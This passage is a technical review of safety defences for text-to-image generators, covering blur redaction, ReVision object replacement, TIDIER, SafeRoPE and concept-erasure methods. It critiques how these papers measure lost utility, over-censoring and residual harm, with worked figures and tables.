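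As with the blurred faces in brain scans, this works because the blurred pixels still depend on the original ones. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025) studied a masked blur with the same formula as the one in Disciplined Diffusion, applied to private details such as faces and licence plates. It found that common software implementations of Gaussian blur can be reversed well enough to break privacy, at least by an attacker who knows exactly how the blur was made. Of the four methods compared, Gaussian blur protected privacy least but left the images most useful for training other models, while a black box over the same area did the reverse. Coarse mosaics, with or without added noise, fell in between, and for most tasks were only slightly less useful than the blur.

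These experiments concern real people, and recognizing a face from a short list is much easier than reconstructing an unknown picture. No one in these studies tried to recover a generated nude from a blurred one. But Disciplined Diffusion generates the forbidden picture first and then returns a version computed from it, so the file may still contain some of the withheld content. Filling the mask with a flat colour would avoid this and leave everything outside the mask just as intact. Zhang and colleagues tried only one way of hiding the region, so their results can't show whether the blur's better appearance is worth the extra risk.

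The blur may also help an attacker, because it shows that the system detected a problem and which part of the picture caused it. Zhang and colleagues argue that redaction deprives attackers of the clear yes-or-no signal they get from a system that blocks pictures, but a visible blur gives much the same signal. Zhang and colleagues took all their harmful prompts from existing collections, so the reported rates don't cover an attacker who keeps rewording a prompt until the blur misses. Attackers also tend to improve once a defence is public, as the face-matching tests on brain scans showed.

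## Replacing one object in a generated scene: fidelity outside the edited region

ReVision, Singh and colleagues' system, replaces a harmful object with something harmless instead of blurring it. For example, it turns a celebrity into an anonymous person or removes a gun from someone's hand. The user gets a picture with no obvious patch, and the file doesn't contain a blurred copy of the forbidden object. But the editor has to invent part of the picture and may change other parts too. Singh and colleagues mostly measure changes to the rest of the picture and say much less about the quality of the invented part.

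### From a finished picture to an edit

ReVision works on finished pictures, unlike methods that intervene during generation or retrain the model, so a service can use it with any image generator. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a vision-language model from Google, receives each picture with a written policy and lists every violation it finds. For each one, it describes the offending item and a harmless replacement, and provides two "blend words" that name the change and the corners of a box around the item. For the old man on the bench, the descriptions might be "image of a man with cigarette in mouth" and "image of a man with nothing in mouth", and the blend words "cigarette" and "nothing".

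An existing editor then makes the change. Soni, Soni and Rambhatla (2025), in *LOCATEdit*, run an image model as two parallel branches from the same starting noise. The source branch reconstructs the original picture, and the target branch draws the replacement. After each denoising step, the editor combines them:

$$\hat z^{\,\text{target}} = M \odot z^{\text{target}} + (1-M)\odot z^{\text{source}}$$

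Here each $z$ is a compressed picture, $\odot$ means multiplication patch by patch, and $M$ is 1 where editing is allowed and 0 elsewhere. Disciplined Diffusion's blurring formula has the same form but works on the pixels of the final picture.

The mask comes from the image model's own attention values, which record how strongly each patch of the picture responds to each word and how closely the patches relate to one another. The responses to the blend words give a rough mask, $m_0$, which tends to be uneven. LOCATEdit smooths it by finding the values $m$ that minimize

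$$J(m) = (m-m_0)^\top \Lambda\,(m-m_0) + \lambda\, m^\top L\, m$$

The first term keeps $m$ close to the rough mask, and $\Lambda$ gives more weight to patches that responded strongly. The second term equals $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(m_i-m_j)^2$, where $S_{ij}$ is the strength of the link between patches $i$ and $j$. It penalizes differences in value between strongly linked patches, which helps fill holes. If half of a jacket responds to the word "jacket", smoothing adds the other half to the mask. A cutoff then turns the smoothed values into the final mask.

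### How an edit reaches a bystander

The smoothing can also spread an edit from one person to another, which Singh and colleagues call *mask spilling*. In their example, a naked woman stands next to a clothed man, and the blend words are "naked" and "clothed". The man's patches respond to "clothed" because the word describes him too, and the model links the two figures because both are people. The mask then grows to cover the man, and the editor redraws him as well.

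Suppose a patch on the woman starts at 0.9 and a patch on the man at 0.2, with a cutoff of 0.4. Without smoothing, the editor would change only the woman's patch. If both starting values have a weight of 1 and the link between the patches has a strength of 1, the editor minimizes

$$(m_1-0.9)^2 + (m_2-0.2)^2 + (m_1-m_2)^2$$

The solution is 0.67 for the woman and 0.43 for the man. Both are now above the cutoff.

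ReVision prevents this by confining the edit to Gemini's box. It converts the box into a grid $G$, which is 1 inside and 0 outside, and replaces the attention mask $M$ with $M' = M \wedge G$, so a patch can change only if it is in both the mask and the box. The attention mask still determines the shape of the edit within the box. A man standing well to one side of the woman keeps his own clothes, but if they are embracing, part of him is inside her box and the edit can still spill onto that part.

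An exact outline would separate them better than a box. Gemini can draw outlines, but Singh and colleagues found that these were often incomplete or missing, whereas Gemini returned a box for every picture.

Their stated aim is integrity, meaning that nothing outside the target may change. The target is the harmful object, but the system can prevent changes only outside the box, which is usually larger than the object.

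### Scores with and without the box

The first version of the paper, from February 2026, used 245 generated pictures. Of these, 170 showed one restricted concept and 75 combined two to four concepts, some of them harmless. A revision in July expanded the benchmark to 800 pictures. Singh and colleagues measured background fidelity outside Gemini's box for LOCATEdit alone and for ReVision, which adds the box. The last column shows how far ReVision's edit moved the picture's CLIP scores away from the harmful description and towards the safe one:

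| Content | LPIPS, no box | LPIPS, with box | PSNR, no box | PSNR, with box | Shift towards safe description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 0.020 | 0.016 | 33.7 dB | 35.3 dB | 0.167 |
| Copyrighted characters | 0.025 | 0.020 | 32.3 dB | 33.1 dB | 0.135 |
| Celebrities | 0.024 | 0.017 | 28.1 dB | 30.2 dB | 0.214 |
| Weapons | 0.091 | 0.020 | 24.8 dB | 34.3 dB | 0.142 |
| Smoking | 0.020 | 0.018 | 33.0 dB | 35.0 dB | 0.009 |
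| Several concepts | 0.166 | 0.058 | 18.2 dB | 28.0 dB | 0.059 |

The box makes little difference in most pictures with one concept, presumably because they contain few other objects for the edit to affect. It matters much more in pictures with several concepts, where the PSNR improvement is equivalent to cutting the typical pixel error from about 12% of the brightness range to 4%. These figures are the same in both versions of the paper, so they probably come from the original 75 pictures.

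Read literally, the integrity property requires zero error outside the target, or an infinite PSNR, so an error of 4% falls short. The error arises because the whole picture passes through the editor, which compresses, reconstructs and decodes it. The editing model, Stable Diffusion 1.5, is also older and smaller than the one that generated the pictures. ReVision edits multiple concepts one after another, so the reconstruction errors may accumulate. Pasting the original pixels back outside the box would remove these errors, but it might leave a visible seam.

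Smoking is the only category in which the edited pictures still matched the harmful description better than the safe one. The small size of a cigarette could have contributed, and so could missed detections, since the policy text in the February version lists drugs and alcohol but not tobacco. The odd replacement word "nothing" probably isn't the cause, because Singh and colleagues also used it for guns and got a large shift.

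Smoking has some of the best background scores in the table, which is what we would expect if the editor had left most of the cigarettes in place.

### A measure satisfied by construction

ReVision's design prevents edits outside the box, and the evaluation measures only the area outside that same box, so the design partly guarantees a good score. The test does confirm that the restriction works, and LOCATEdit's scores show that without it, edits spilling into the rest of the image are a real problem. But the test can't show whether Gemini put the box in the right place.

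If the box is too large, the editor can change more of the picture, and the evaluation leaves out more of the damage. With a box around the old man's whole body, no change to his face, hands or coat would count against the editor. If the box is too small, the end of the cigarette may fall outside it and stay in the picture, which counts as good preservation. If the box is in the wrong place, it may not overlap the attention mask at all, in which case ReVision edits nothing and gets the best background score it can.

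Even a perfectly placed box can contain a lot of harmless content. A cigarette 100 pixels long and 10 pixels wide, lying at 45 degrees, covers 1,000 pixels, but the smallest upright box around it covers about 6,050. About five-sixths of the area left out of the score is mouth, fingers and background. The attention mask may well leave most of that area unchanged, but background fidelity can't show whether it does.

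Filling the box with solid black would give an LPIPS of 0 and an infinite PSNR outside it, so this crude redaction would beat ReVision on every background measure. Replacement is supposed to be better because the inside of the box still looks like part of the scene, but the background measures exclude that region. In the fidelity test, Singh and colleagues compare ReVision only with LOCATEdit, which is ReVision's own editor without the restriction. They don't compare ReVision with a black or blurred box.

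Tests of mri_reface on brain scans avoided this problem. The program is designed to leave the inside of the skull unchanged, so researchers compared measurements instead of voxels.

### Editing regions marked by people

Image-editing researchers already had a way to make the background score independent of the editor. *Direct Inversion* (2023) introduced PIE-Bench, a set of 700 pictures covering ten kinds of edit, such as deleting an object or changing its colour. Each picture comes with a mask marking where the edit should happen, and the evaluation computes PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS outside it. People drew the masks by hand, according to *Don't Forget your Inverse DDIM for Image Editing* (2025). *Consistent-Inversion* (2026) still uses the benchmark.

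Soni and colleagues tested LOCATEdit on PIE-Bench. Their editor needs only the two descriptions and the blend words, so the evaluators could reserve the hand-drawn mask for scoring. The score would worsen if the editor altered a bystander or chose the wrong object. ReVision's benchmark has no human-drawn boxes or outlines, so nobody can check Gemini's boxes in this way. Drawing outlines for the 75 pictures with several concepts would take modest work, and Singh and colleagues could then rescore their existing edits without rerunning the system.

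Even with an independent mask, an evaluation still needs to test whether the edit worked, because background scores alone can favor a weaker edit. In one experiment, *Direct Inversion* added a correction that pulled the edited picture back towards the original at each step. The area outside the mask then matched the original more closely, with PSNR rising from 27.22 to 27.66 dB and LPIPS falling from 0.055 to 0.050. But the CLIP score for the edited region fell from 22.10 to 20.27, which suggests that the edit had become weaker.

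### Inside the box

Of Singh and colleagues' tests, the one on copyrighted characters comes closest to measuring whether a replacement is useful. They edited 100 pictures of ten characters, including Batman and Hello Kitty, and used a vision-language model to look for characters in the results. The model recognized the original character in only 2 pictures. It reported a character of some kind in 15, often with a generic label such as "superhero" or "cat character".

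Singh and colleagues interpret the generic labels as a sign that the pictures kept the broad category the user asked for. But they count five characters that got no such labels, including Superman and Thor, as successful removals. The same rate can't show preserved meaning when it is high and successful removal when it is low. The test therefore doesn't settle whether the edited figure still looks like a superhero, which someone making a superhero birthday card would want to know.

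The celebrity test does check for one harm a replacement can cause. After editing, a face detector no longer recognized any of the four original celebrities. Its best match for the new faces was another celebrity, with average confidence between 0.11 and 0.26, compared with 0.87 or more for the originals. This suggests the editor wasn't replacing one famous face with another, though the test can't rule out a resemblance to someone who isn't famous.

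The replacement can also clash with the rest of the picture. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that the older editing model sometimes causes minor style inconsistencies inside the edited region, but they don't measure how often these occur or how severe they are.

### Missed harm, false alarms and delay

All of this depends on Gemini detecting the harmful item. In the revised paper, its detection accuracy is 88.4%. This figure is recall, the share of harmful cases that Gemini detects, so more than one in nine are left unedited. Recall for nudity is only 59.3%.

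The February version reports that NudeNet's average score fell from 70.51 to 0 after editing, meaning it found no nudity in the results. That can't describe the whole system if Gemini misses four in ten nude pictures, because those would reach the user unchanged. The zero must come from pictures that Gemini had flagged, or from a smaller set on which Gemini did better. A user who wants a nude picture can also try again, which requires no skill. If misses were independent, two attempts would get at least one picture past the detector 65% of the time. Misses on similar pictures probably aren't independent, so the true rate could be lower.

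Recall does not measure false alarms. A detector that flagged every picture would have 100% recall, and ReVision would then edit things that nobody wanted removed. Background fidelity would still look excellent, since all the damage would be inside the boxes. To find the false-alarm rate, Singh and colleagues would need to run the detector on ordinary harmless pictures, a test also missing for Disciplined Diffusion.

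Users also have to wait. For a picture with one harmful concept, Gemini's analysis takes one to two seconds, and editing takes another one to two on an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip. With up to four concepts, the analysis takes six to seven seconds and the edits four to five, for a total of 10 to 12 seconds. Singh and colleagues consider this acceptable for a service that puts safety ahead of speed. Every user has to wait for the analysis, including those who asked for nothing harmful, but only flagged pictures take extra time for editing.

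### Comparison with other editors of finished pictures

*USD* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier system that finds harm by mapping the objects in a picture and the relationships between them. The relationships distinguish a knife at someone's throat from a knife on a kitchen table. The paper reports that USD removed 95% of harmful content while preserving 76.34% of "image consistency".

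Singh and colleagues restate this as about 76% preservation of benign content and cite it as evidence that precise editing is hard. But the consistency score may not measure preservation of benign content alone. If it covers the whole picture, it also falls when the system successfully changes the harmful part. A system that preserved all the benign content but changed a harmful region filling a quarter of the picture might then score about 75%. The 76% also can't be compared with ReVision's LPIPS of 0.058, which excludes the edited region. Singh and colleagues couldn't run USD on their own pictures because its code wasn't public and its paper didn't give enough detail to rebuild it.

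Other developers don't aim to leave the background unchanged. *SafeEditor* (2025) presents a model that edits a finished picture over several rounds, tries to stay faithful to what the user meant, and can use abstraction or stylization to make content safe. Redrawing a violent battle scene as a loose sketch would violate ReVision's integrity property across almost the whole image. A measure of background fidelity would therefore rank the sketch below a photorealistic battle in which the soldiers are empty-handed, even though the sketch might suit an illustrator better.

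### What 35 students were asked

Singh and colleagues say that their human study covers damage inside the box. In that study, 35 second-year computer science students looked at 36 pictures, 18 original and 18 edited. For each picture, they answered yes, no or unsure to whether it contained a recognizable copyrighted character, drugs or alcohol, weapons or violence, a public figure, or nudity. The students recognized restricted content in about 96% of judgments on the original pictures and in 10.16% of those on the edited ones.

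The lower figure depends on two decisions about how to count. The students said yes in 15.40% of judgments on edited pictures, but Singh and colleagues then excluded answers that gave only a generic description, such as "superhero". This is reasonable for copyright, but they don't describe doing the same for the original pictures, so 96% against 15% is the more even comparison. They also counted "unsure" as not recognized. They call this conservative, but for the edited pictures it favors the system, because a student who half recognizes a celebrity counts as a success.

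Each group of 18 pictures produced 630 judgments, which makes the result look more precise than it is. If all 630 were independent, a 95% confidence interval around 10.16% would run from about 8% to 13%. But students looking at the same picture are likely to agree. At the extreme, everyone might have recognized the content in two of the edited pictures and no one in the other 16, which would give a rate of 11%. The effective sample would then be 18 pictures, and the interval would run from about 3% to 33%. The real uncertainty is between these two extremes, depending on how much the students agreed about each picture.

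The fall from 96% is far too large to be chance. However, 18 edited pictures spread over five categories leave only a few for each, so the study can't show whether ReVision works worse on cigarettes than on cartoon characters. It also says little about harm that the detector misses. If all 18 edited pictures had got past that step, and Gemini catches 88.4% of harmful cases, the expected recognition rate for the whole system is

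$$0.884 \times 10.2\% + 0.116 \times 96\% \approx 20\%$$

or about twice the reported figure.

None of the questions was about usefulness. A student who saw a man with a smeared mouth and six fingers would correctly answer that the picture contained no drugs, weapons or nudity, and the answer would count in ReVision's favour. Singh and colleagues also deliberately avoided showing anyone an original and its edited version together, because a student who had just seen Batman would more easily recognize what was left of him. That was sensible for a test of recognition, but judging whether an edited picture still serves its purpose requires knowing what the user asked for. A second group of raters could have seen each edited picture next to its prompt and said whether they would still use it.

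## Intervening during generation or in the model: damage to related concepts

Some systems steer the picture away from harmful content as it forms, and others erase the harmful concept from the model. Unlike systems that edit finished pictures, they usually can't leave most of the pixels unchanged, because each round of denoising starts from the result of the last one, so a correction in one corner can spread across the picture. Running the same prompt and seed without the defense still gives a picture to compare with, but there may be no region where the two should match exactly. Erasing a concept can also damage pictures that were never going to contain it.

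### Rewinding a picture and correcting it

Kaippilly Mana, Pawar and colleagues (2026), in *TIDIER*, try to stop hateful stereotypes. These are awkward to detect because the parts are often harmless. A Muslim man and a weapon may each be acceptable in a picture, while the two together reproduce a stereotype. TIDIER stores 49 harmful concepts in a graph, each with a neutral counterpart. While the model is drawing, TIDIER decodes a preview, turns it into an embedding $v_t$ and computes

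$$m(t) = \max_c \langle v_t, \mu_c\rangle - \max_s \langle v_t, \nu_s\rangle$$

where $\mu_c$ represents harmful concept $c$ and $\nu_s$ represents safe context $s$. A high value means that the preview resembles something harmful more than it resembles anything safe.

Harmful and harmless pictures are hard to tell apart until near the end of generation, so TIDIER checks at step 46 of 50. If it finds harm, it redraws the picture from step 18 with a repaired prompt. It can also blend in a neutral reference picture, either everywhere (global repair) or only where the model's attention to the harmful concept is strongest (localized repair). An iterative version repeats the correction, keeping a change only if it improves the harm score without losing too much fidelity.

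| Correction | Harm score | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 0.00 |
| Rewind and repaired prompt only | 0.62 | 0.14 |
| Global repair | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| Localized repair | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Iterative repair | 0.24 | 0.28 |

Localized repair changes the picture less than global repair and is just as safe, which is direct evidence for confining a correction to the part of the picture that needs it. The uncorrected picture has an LPIPS of 0, so LPIPS here must be measured against the undefended output, unlike in the Disciplined Diffusion results. But the score covers the whole picture, including the stereotype that was supposed to change. Rewinding alone produces 0.14, so some of the 0.25 for localized repair probably comes from redrawing areas that had nothing wrong.

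The harm score is TIDIER's own, and the iterative version keeps or rejects changes based on it, so the fall from 0.86 to 0.24 overstates the improvement. An independent classifier, LlavaGuard, showed a smaller improvement on a test set that included harmless prompts. Average toxicity fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on one model and from 0.28 to 0.10 on another. Repairing the prompt before generation had already lowered it to 0.24 and 0.16, so steering the image reduced it by only a further 0.03 and 0.06.

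Kaippilly Mana and colleagues also tested TIDIER's prompt repair on 200 harmless prompts that mention sensitive identities, such as "a Muslim architect". It wrongly censored 12% of them, compared with 26% for Safe Latent Diffusion and 29% for SAFREE, another steering method. A language model instructed to rewrite prompts had the lowest toxicity, 0.12 compared with TIDIER's 0.21, but wrongly censored 82% of the harmless prompts, mostly by deleting the identity. Someone who compared only toxicity would choose the rewriter. Testing on captions of everyday scenes might also miss this over-censoring, since few mention a religion or a sexual orientation.

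### Rotating vectors inside the network

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SafeRoPE*, confine their correction to certain directions in the network's internal calculations instead of an area of the picture. They work on FLUX.1-dev, which has over 1,000 attention heads, small units that relate parts of the prompt and picture to one another. In some heads, the vectors for words that trigger nudity lie mostly along a few directions. If $P$ projects a vector $q$ onto those directions, its risk score is

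$$\mathrm{LRS}(q) = \frac{\lVert Pq\rVert^2}{\lVert q\rVert^2}$$

which runs from 0 to 1. SafeRoPE rotates that part of the vector, by an amount that depends on the score, and leaves the rest of the vector unchanged.

On 854 sexual prompts from I2P, the share of pictures that NudeNet flagged fell from 10.3% to 7.0% (from about 88 pictures to 60). On a harder set, Unsafe-1K, it fell from 38.8% to 15.4%, though Yang and colleagues also drew their training prompts from that set. They measured utility on 1,000 COCO captions. The CLIP score stayed at 31.3, and FID (lower is better) improved from 76.8 to 68.9.

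The better FID is a reason for caution, because it would have stayed at 76.8 if SafeRoPE had left harmless pictures alone. The rotation must have changed some of them. Training used COCO photographs to keep harmless output stable, which may have made the pictures look more like those photographs. COCO captions rarely describe anything close to nudity, and Yang and colleagues didn't test prompts for swimwear, breastfeeding or classical sculpture, where a mistaken rotation seems most likely.

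### Harmless concepts that move with the harmful one

Concept erasure often works by changing the model so that a prompt for violence, for example, produces roughly what an empty prompt would. In *Safety Without Semantic Disruptions*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) suspected that this also affects nearby concepts. They give examples from SafeCLIP, a text encoder retrained to remove unsafe content. A prompt for a chef slicing meat produced a picture with no knife and no meat. In another picture, a dog replaced a boy, which they attribute to the word "red" in the prompt being close to blood.

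To measure the effect, they took the seven categories of harm in I2P, from hate to illegal activity, and asked ChatGPT for ten harmless associations with each. They generated 100 pictures per phrase. For a phrase $x$ and an empty prompt $\varnothing$, the shift is

$$\Delta(x) = \cos\big(\hat f(x), \hat f(\varnothing)\big) - \cos\big(f(x), f(\varnothing)\big)$$

where $f$ gives the original model's picture and $\hat f$ the edited model's. A positive shift means that the phrase now produces something more like the picture for no prompt at all. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but interprets a higher number this way.) For SafeCLIP, they compared text embeddings instead of pictures, so its shifts aren't strictly comparable with the others.

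Their Safety Disruption Index combines the average shift of the harmless neighbours, $\bar\Delta_P$, with $\bar S$, the share of pictures from harmful prompts that at least one of two detectors flags as unsafe:

$$I = 1 - \tfrac12\left(\bar S + \bar\Delta_P\right)$$

A perfect model scores 1, which the paper reports as 100. The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.4, with shifts multiplied by 100. UCE recalculates the weights that connect the text to the picture, and Receler attaches small "eraser" modules to the network.

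| Model | Shift of removed concepts | Shift of neighbours | Unsafe pictures | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0 | 0 | 48.9% | 75.6 |
| SafeCLIP | 16.6 | 17.5 | 32.6% | 75.0 |
| UCE | 18.3 | 13.5 | 31.3% | 77.6 |
| Receler | 12.8 | 13.8 | 27.0% | 79.6 |

With SafeCLIP and Receler, the harmless neighbours moved slightly further than the concepts the developers wanted to remove. The gap was widest for Receler on shocking content, where the removed concept moved by 6.7 and its neighbours by 17.8.

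SafeCLIP scores just below the unedited model, although it prevented a third of the unsafe pictures. This ranking depends on the index's equal weights, which make one percentage point of unsafe pictures count as much as a shift of 0.01 in cosine similarity. The paper doesn't justify this equivalence. If safety had a weight of 0.52 instead of 0.5, SafeCLIP would score higher than the unedited model.

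The scores also depend on the choice of harmful prompts. In their supplement, Vice and colleagues repeat the calculation with another dataset, ViSU, on which the unedited model's output is unsafe only 26.2% of the time. There is less harm to prevent, so the same neighbour shifts count for more, and all three edited models score below the unedited one. UCE drops from second among the three to last.

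A bigger problem is that Vice and colleagues assume zero disruption when they compute the index for any method that steers generation without editing the model, including their own. Their method mixes two parallel generations, one guided by the user's prompt and the other by a safe phrase such as "full clothing", and it scores 93.6 at its strongest setting. They reason that a harmless prompt goes through unchanged, but this is true only if the detector never flags a phrase like "killer instincts". In their safety tests they used the datasets' labels in place of the detector, so the detector's mistakes don't affect the results.

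The assumption is harder to defend for Safe Latent Diffusion, since its strongest setting lowered CLIP scores even on ordinary captions in the SafeGen tests. According to the supplement, its pictures at this setting also collapsed into a few tight clusters, almost as badly as SafeCLIP's. The index includes none of this, and it also leaves out that FID worsened from 46.5 to 57.1 at the researchers' own strongest setting.

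### What counts as a neighbour

ChatGPT's associations are mostly idioms. Those for violence include "slashing prices" and "taking a stab at it", and those for sexual content include "teasing out details" and "flirting with disaster". Few people would ask for pictures of these. An unedited model might well draw a knife for "taking a stab at it", and a shift away from that image isn't obviously damage. The chef slicing meat is a much more persuasive example, but it isn't on the list. The list also has no unrelated phrases to compare against, such as "a bowl of fruit", so an average shift of 13.5 could mean damage to concepts related to the harm or a small change to everything.

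Shared words do cause real errors, though. *UnHype* (2026), which presents another erasure method, acknowledges that the method responds partly to keywords, so it may alter pictures when a prompt uses "nude" or "naked" innocently. The paper's examples are cosmetics colours, animal names and medical illustrations. A prompt for nude lipstick is a better test than an idiom, because somebody would actually want the picture.

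Other related concepts share no words with the harmful one but appear in the same images. *Co-occurring Associated REtained concepts in Diffusion Unlearning* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that several methods for erasing nudity also stopped the model from drawing people, even when the prompt was just "A person". Erasing Van Gogh's style also removed stars. Kim, Lee and colleagues argue that FID and CLIP score miss such losses because neither measures whether a particular concept is present.

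Their replacement is to prompt the edited model for the harmless concept and count how often CLIP matches the picture to that word better than to any of 80 unrelated object names. These counts correlated at 0.905 with counts by people. The main exception was a method that drew degraded human figures, which people could still count but CLIP often couldn't recognize. The lower score seems right in that case. The weakness is that each erased concept has only one test word, so a model could pass on "person" and still fail on "swimmer".

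### Do other benchmarks find the same damage?

*EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) provides the comparison missing from the list of idioms. It tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, checking both random concepts and ones similar to the erased concept. Most methods preserved the similar concepts less well, so the damage tends to concentrate near the target, though FID mostly stayed level or improved. None of the nine papers on erasure methods that Wei and colleagues reviewed had tested similar concepts.

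In *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025) measured how damage to other concepts varies with their distance from the erased one. They combined 79 everyday objects with sizes, colours and materials to make 5,056 prompts, and tested six erasure methods. The unedited model correctly drew the concepts meant to be kept about 92% of the time, while the edited models did so 53–67% of the time. Accuracy was lowest for the concepts closest to the erased one. After "blue couch" was erased, for instance, the models could no longer draw a blue chair.

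The same methods also erased too little. After they erased "vehicle", prompts for particular vehicles still produced a vehicle more than 90% of the time. Concepts in these models evidently don't have the same boundaries as the English words for them.

Saha and colleagues also used prompts that combine an erased object with a permitted one, similar to the request for a smoker and a red bicycle. After "bench" was erased, a model asked for a wooden bench and a bird could produce a wooden bird. The permitted object wrongly took on the other object's attribute about 35% of the time in the unedited model and 52% to 61% of the time after erasure, as measured with CLIP.

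Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *Erasing More Than Intended?*, separate several kinds of neighbour. After erasing "cat" they ask for a tiger, after Van Gogh they ask for Cézanne, and after "sun" they ask for the moon. The table shows how often CLIP recognized the requested concept. The first column is for erased objects, where lower is better:

| Method | Erased object | Similar-looking objects | Similar artists | Other half of a pair |
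|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 86.5% | 85.0% | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| UCE | 41.8% | 82.7% | 61.0% | 86.1% |
| ESD | 24.5% | 65.9% | 40.3% | 70.6% |
| MACE | 15.6% | 66.4% | 49.2% | 70.7% |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7% | 64.3% | 27.4% | 64.6% |
| Receler | 8.1% | 65.4% | 22.8% | 57.5% |

UCE does less damage to related concepts than the other four methods, but it also leaves the erased object recognizable in two out of five pictures. The other four differ very little on similar-looking objects but a lot on artists. A developer who tested only tigers would think Receler and MACE were about equally selective, and only later find that Receler had lost most of the painters whose style resembles Van Gogh's.

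The two benchmarks give different results for UCE. Amara and colleagues found that recognition of similar-looking objects fell by 2 percentage points, while Saha and colleagues found a drop of 25 points across everything UCE was meant to keep. Both edited Stable Diffusion 1.4 and used CLIP to recognize the results. The most likely explanation is that Saha and colleagues used prompts such as a small red wooden car, which gave the model more details to get wrong. A paper could report either number as UCE's side effect, so it needs to describe its prompts as fully as its method.

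Newer methods may do less damage. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (2026) reports that its method erased Snoopy more thoroughly than an earlier one, AdaVD, while better preserving other cartoon characters, dogs and legislators. But when the new method erased several characters at once, it removed Mickey Mouse less completely, so the trade-off remains.

### Sampling prompts by closeness to the harm

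An average over ordinary prompts can hide this kind of damage because few of the prompts are close to the harm. It can hide the damage from false alarms in Disciplined Diffusion for the same reason. A proper risk-utility map can also have this problem. *Enabling Preference-driven Unlearning in Few-step Distilled Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) provides such a map by running its method at five strengths and plotting nudity removal against LPIPS. But the LPIPS scores come from benign prompts borrowed from another study, and prompts chosen for closeness to nudity might rank the methods differently.

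The alternative is to choose harmless prompts at several distances from the harm and report each distance separately, with unrelated prompts as a control. Saha and colleagues measured distance by the cosine similarity between text embeddings and by the number of attributes that have to change, so a red car is one step from a blue car. Both measures are easy to compute, but neither is designed to find concepts that merely appear in the same picture as the harmful one, like the person in a nude. Kim and colleagues found such concepts by generating pictures of the harmful concept and listing the words that CLIP most often matched to those pictures. That seems a sounder starting point than asking a chatbot for associations, although someone still has to remove the harmful words from the list.

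For a school service that forbids smoking, the nearest prompts might include a man with a lollipop stick in his mouth, a steaming cup of coffee, a chimney, smoked salmon and an old man sitting on a park bench with nothing in his hands. The evaluator should first check, as Amara and colleagues did, that the model can draw each of them without the safety step. Otherwise, the model's own failures would be wrongly attributed to that step.

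These prompts are also needed for systems that only blur or redraw a region, because a redaction can cover a small area and still change what the image means. If a detector mistakes the lollipop for a cigarette, it may mask very little and leave every other pixel unchanged. Background fidelity will then be perfect, even though the child who asked for a picture of a lollipop gets a picture of a man with a blurred mouth.

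## What the cases share, and a measurement procedure built on them

Every study so far compares altered material with some unaltered version, and nearly all measure both a loss and a remaining risk. The table compares the main cases. Its last column names something the researchers did not measure that could have changed their conclusion.

| Case | Compared with | Utility measure | Risk measure | Attacker | Not measured |
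|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in a housing survey | Original records | Precision of an average | Correct record matches | Holds exact copies of the original amounts | Other analyses |
| Masked labour survey | Original file | Overlap of confidence intervals, similarity of distributions | Correct record links | Knows several variables exactly | Other strengths of each method |
| Defaced scans, photograph test | Intact scans | Brain measurements | People matched to their scans | Has photographs and face-recognition software | Matches through the brain itself |
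| Defaced scans, ADNI4 | Intact scans | The study's routine measurements | Raters' view of how recognizable the faces were | None | Matches with real photographs |
| Unsafe2Safe | Original photographs | Accuracy of models trained on the edited pictures | Similarity of faces and text, a model's rating | None | Blurring or blanking the same content |
| Disciplined Diffusion | Probably the COCO photographs | CLIP score and LPIPS on harmless prompts | Detected body parts, a second checker | Fixed lists of prompts | Loss in the pictures it redacted |
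| ReVision | Undefended pictures | Similarity outside the detector's box | Detectors and 35 students | Ready-made attack images | Damage inside the box |
| TIDIER | Undefended pictures | Similarity over the whole picture, harmless prompts censored | Its own harm score, an independent classifier | Fixed lists of prompts | Whether the corrected pictures were still usable |
| Concept erasure | Unedited model | Related concepts it can still draw | Erased concepts it can still draw | Ordinary prompts | Use by people |

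The survey and brain-scan researchers measured results that people wanted from the data, such as average income or brain volume. Disciplined Diffusion, ReVision and TIDIER include no equivalent measurement, and their attackers are weaker.

### Where the analogy with anonymized data fails

An altered survey record can be wrong about the real household it describes, but a generated picture has no true original. The undefended output, made without the safety step, is only one of many pictures that would have suited the user. If the safety step turns a bicycle to face the other way, the picture differs from that output but is no worse. The undefended output is useful for finding what changed, but it doesn't define what the user needed.

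The prompt can also be a wrong record of what an image contains, because image models sometimes leave out part of the prompt. Singh and colleagues found that many pictures generated from prompts for naked men showed a man who was clothed or only partly undressed. Their scoring still counted each of these as a miss if the detector didn't flag it, so ReVision's low recall for nudity may partly reflect correct decisions. An evaluator who trusts the prompt can make the same mistake with legitimate content, by concluding that the safety step removed a bicycle that the model never drew.

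An image service can also take the cigarette out of the prompt and generate a new picture within seconds, whereas a statistical agency can't rerun a survey in the hope of less revealing answers. Redaction should therefore be compared with generating a new picture as well as with refusing.

The two fields also define harm differently. A snooper's match to a record is factually right or wrong, but whether a picture is harmful depends on a policy. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues acknowledge that their harmful concepts and neutral replacements reflect value judgements, mostly from English-language sources, that may not transfer to other cultures. A rate of residual harm means little without the policy used to define harm, and rates from studies with different policies aren't comparable.

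Some harm comes from how parts of an output combine, so masking one part may not remove it. Kaippilly Mana and colleagues repaired 430 prompts that linked a person to a stereotyped object or action. Replacing only the person left 76% of the stereotypes intact, replacing only the object left 41%, and replacing the whole phrase left 8%. These were edits to text, but masking one figure in a picture would presumably have the same problem. Survey data has a similar problem, since several ordinary details can together identify a household. The agency can count how many households share those details, but no count can determine whether a man standing near a weapon is a stereotype.

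The person making a request may be the adversary. A data snooper works with a file that the agency designed, while a user of an image service writes the prompt, sees the result and can try again. That user may want exactly the part that the system removes, in which case the loss is intended. An evaluator therefore has to decide which requests are legitimate before counting any losses.

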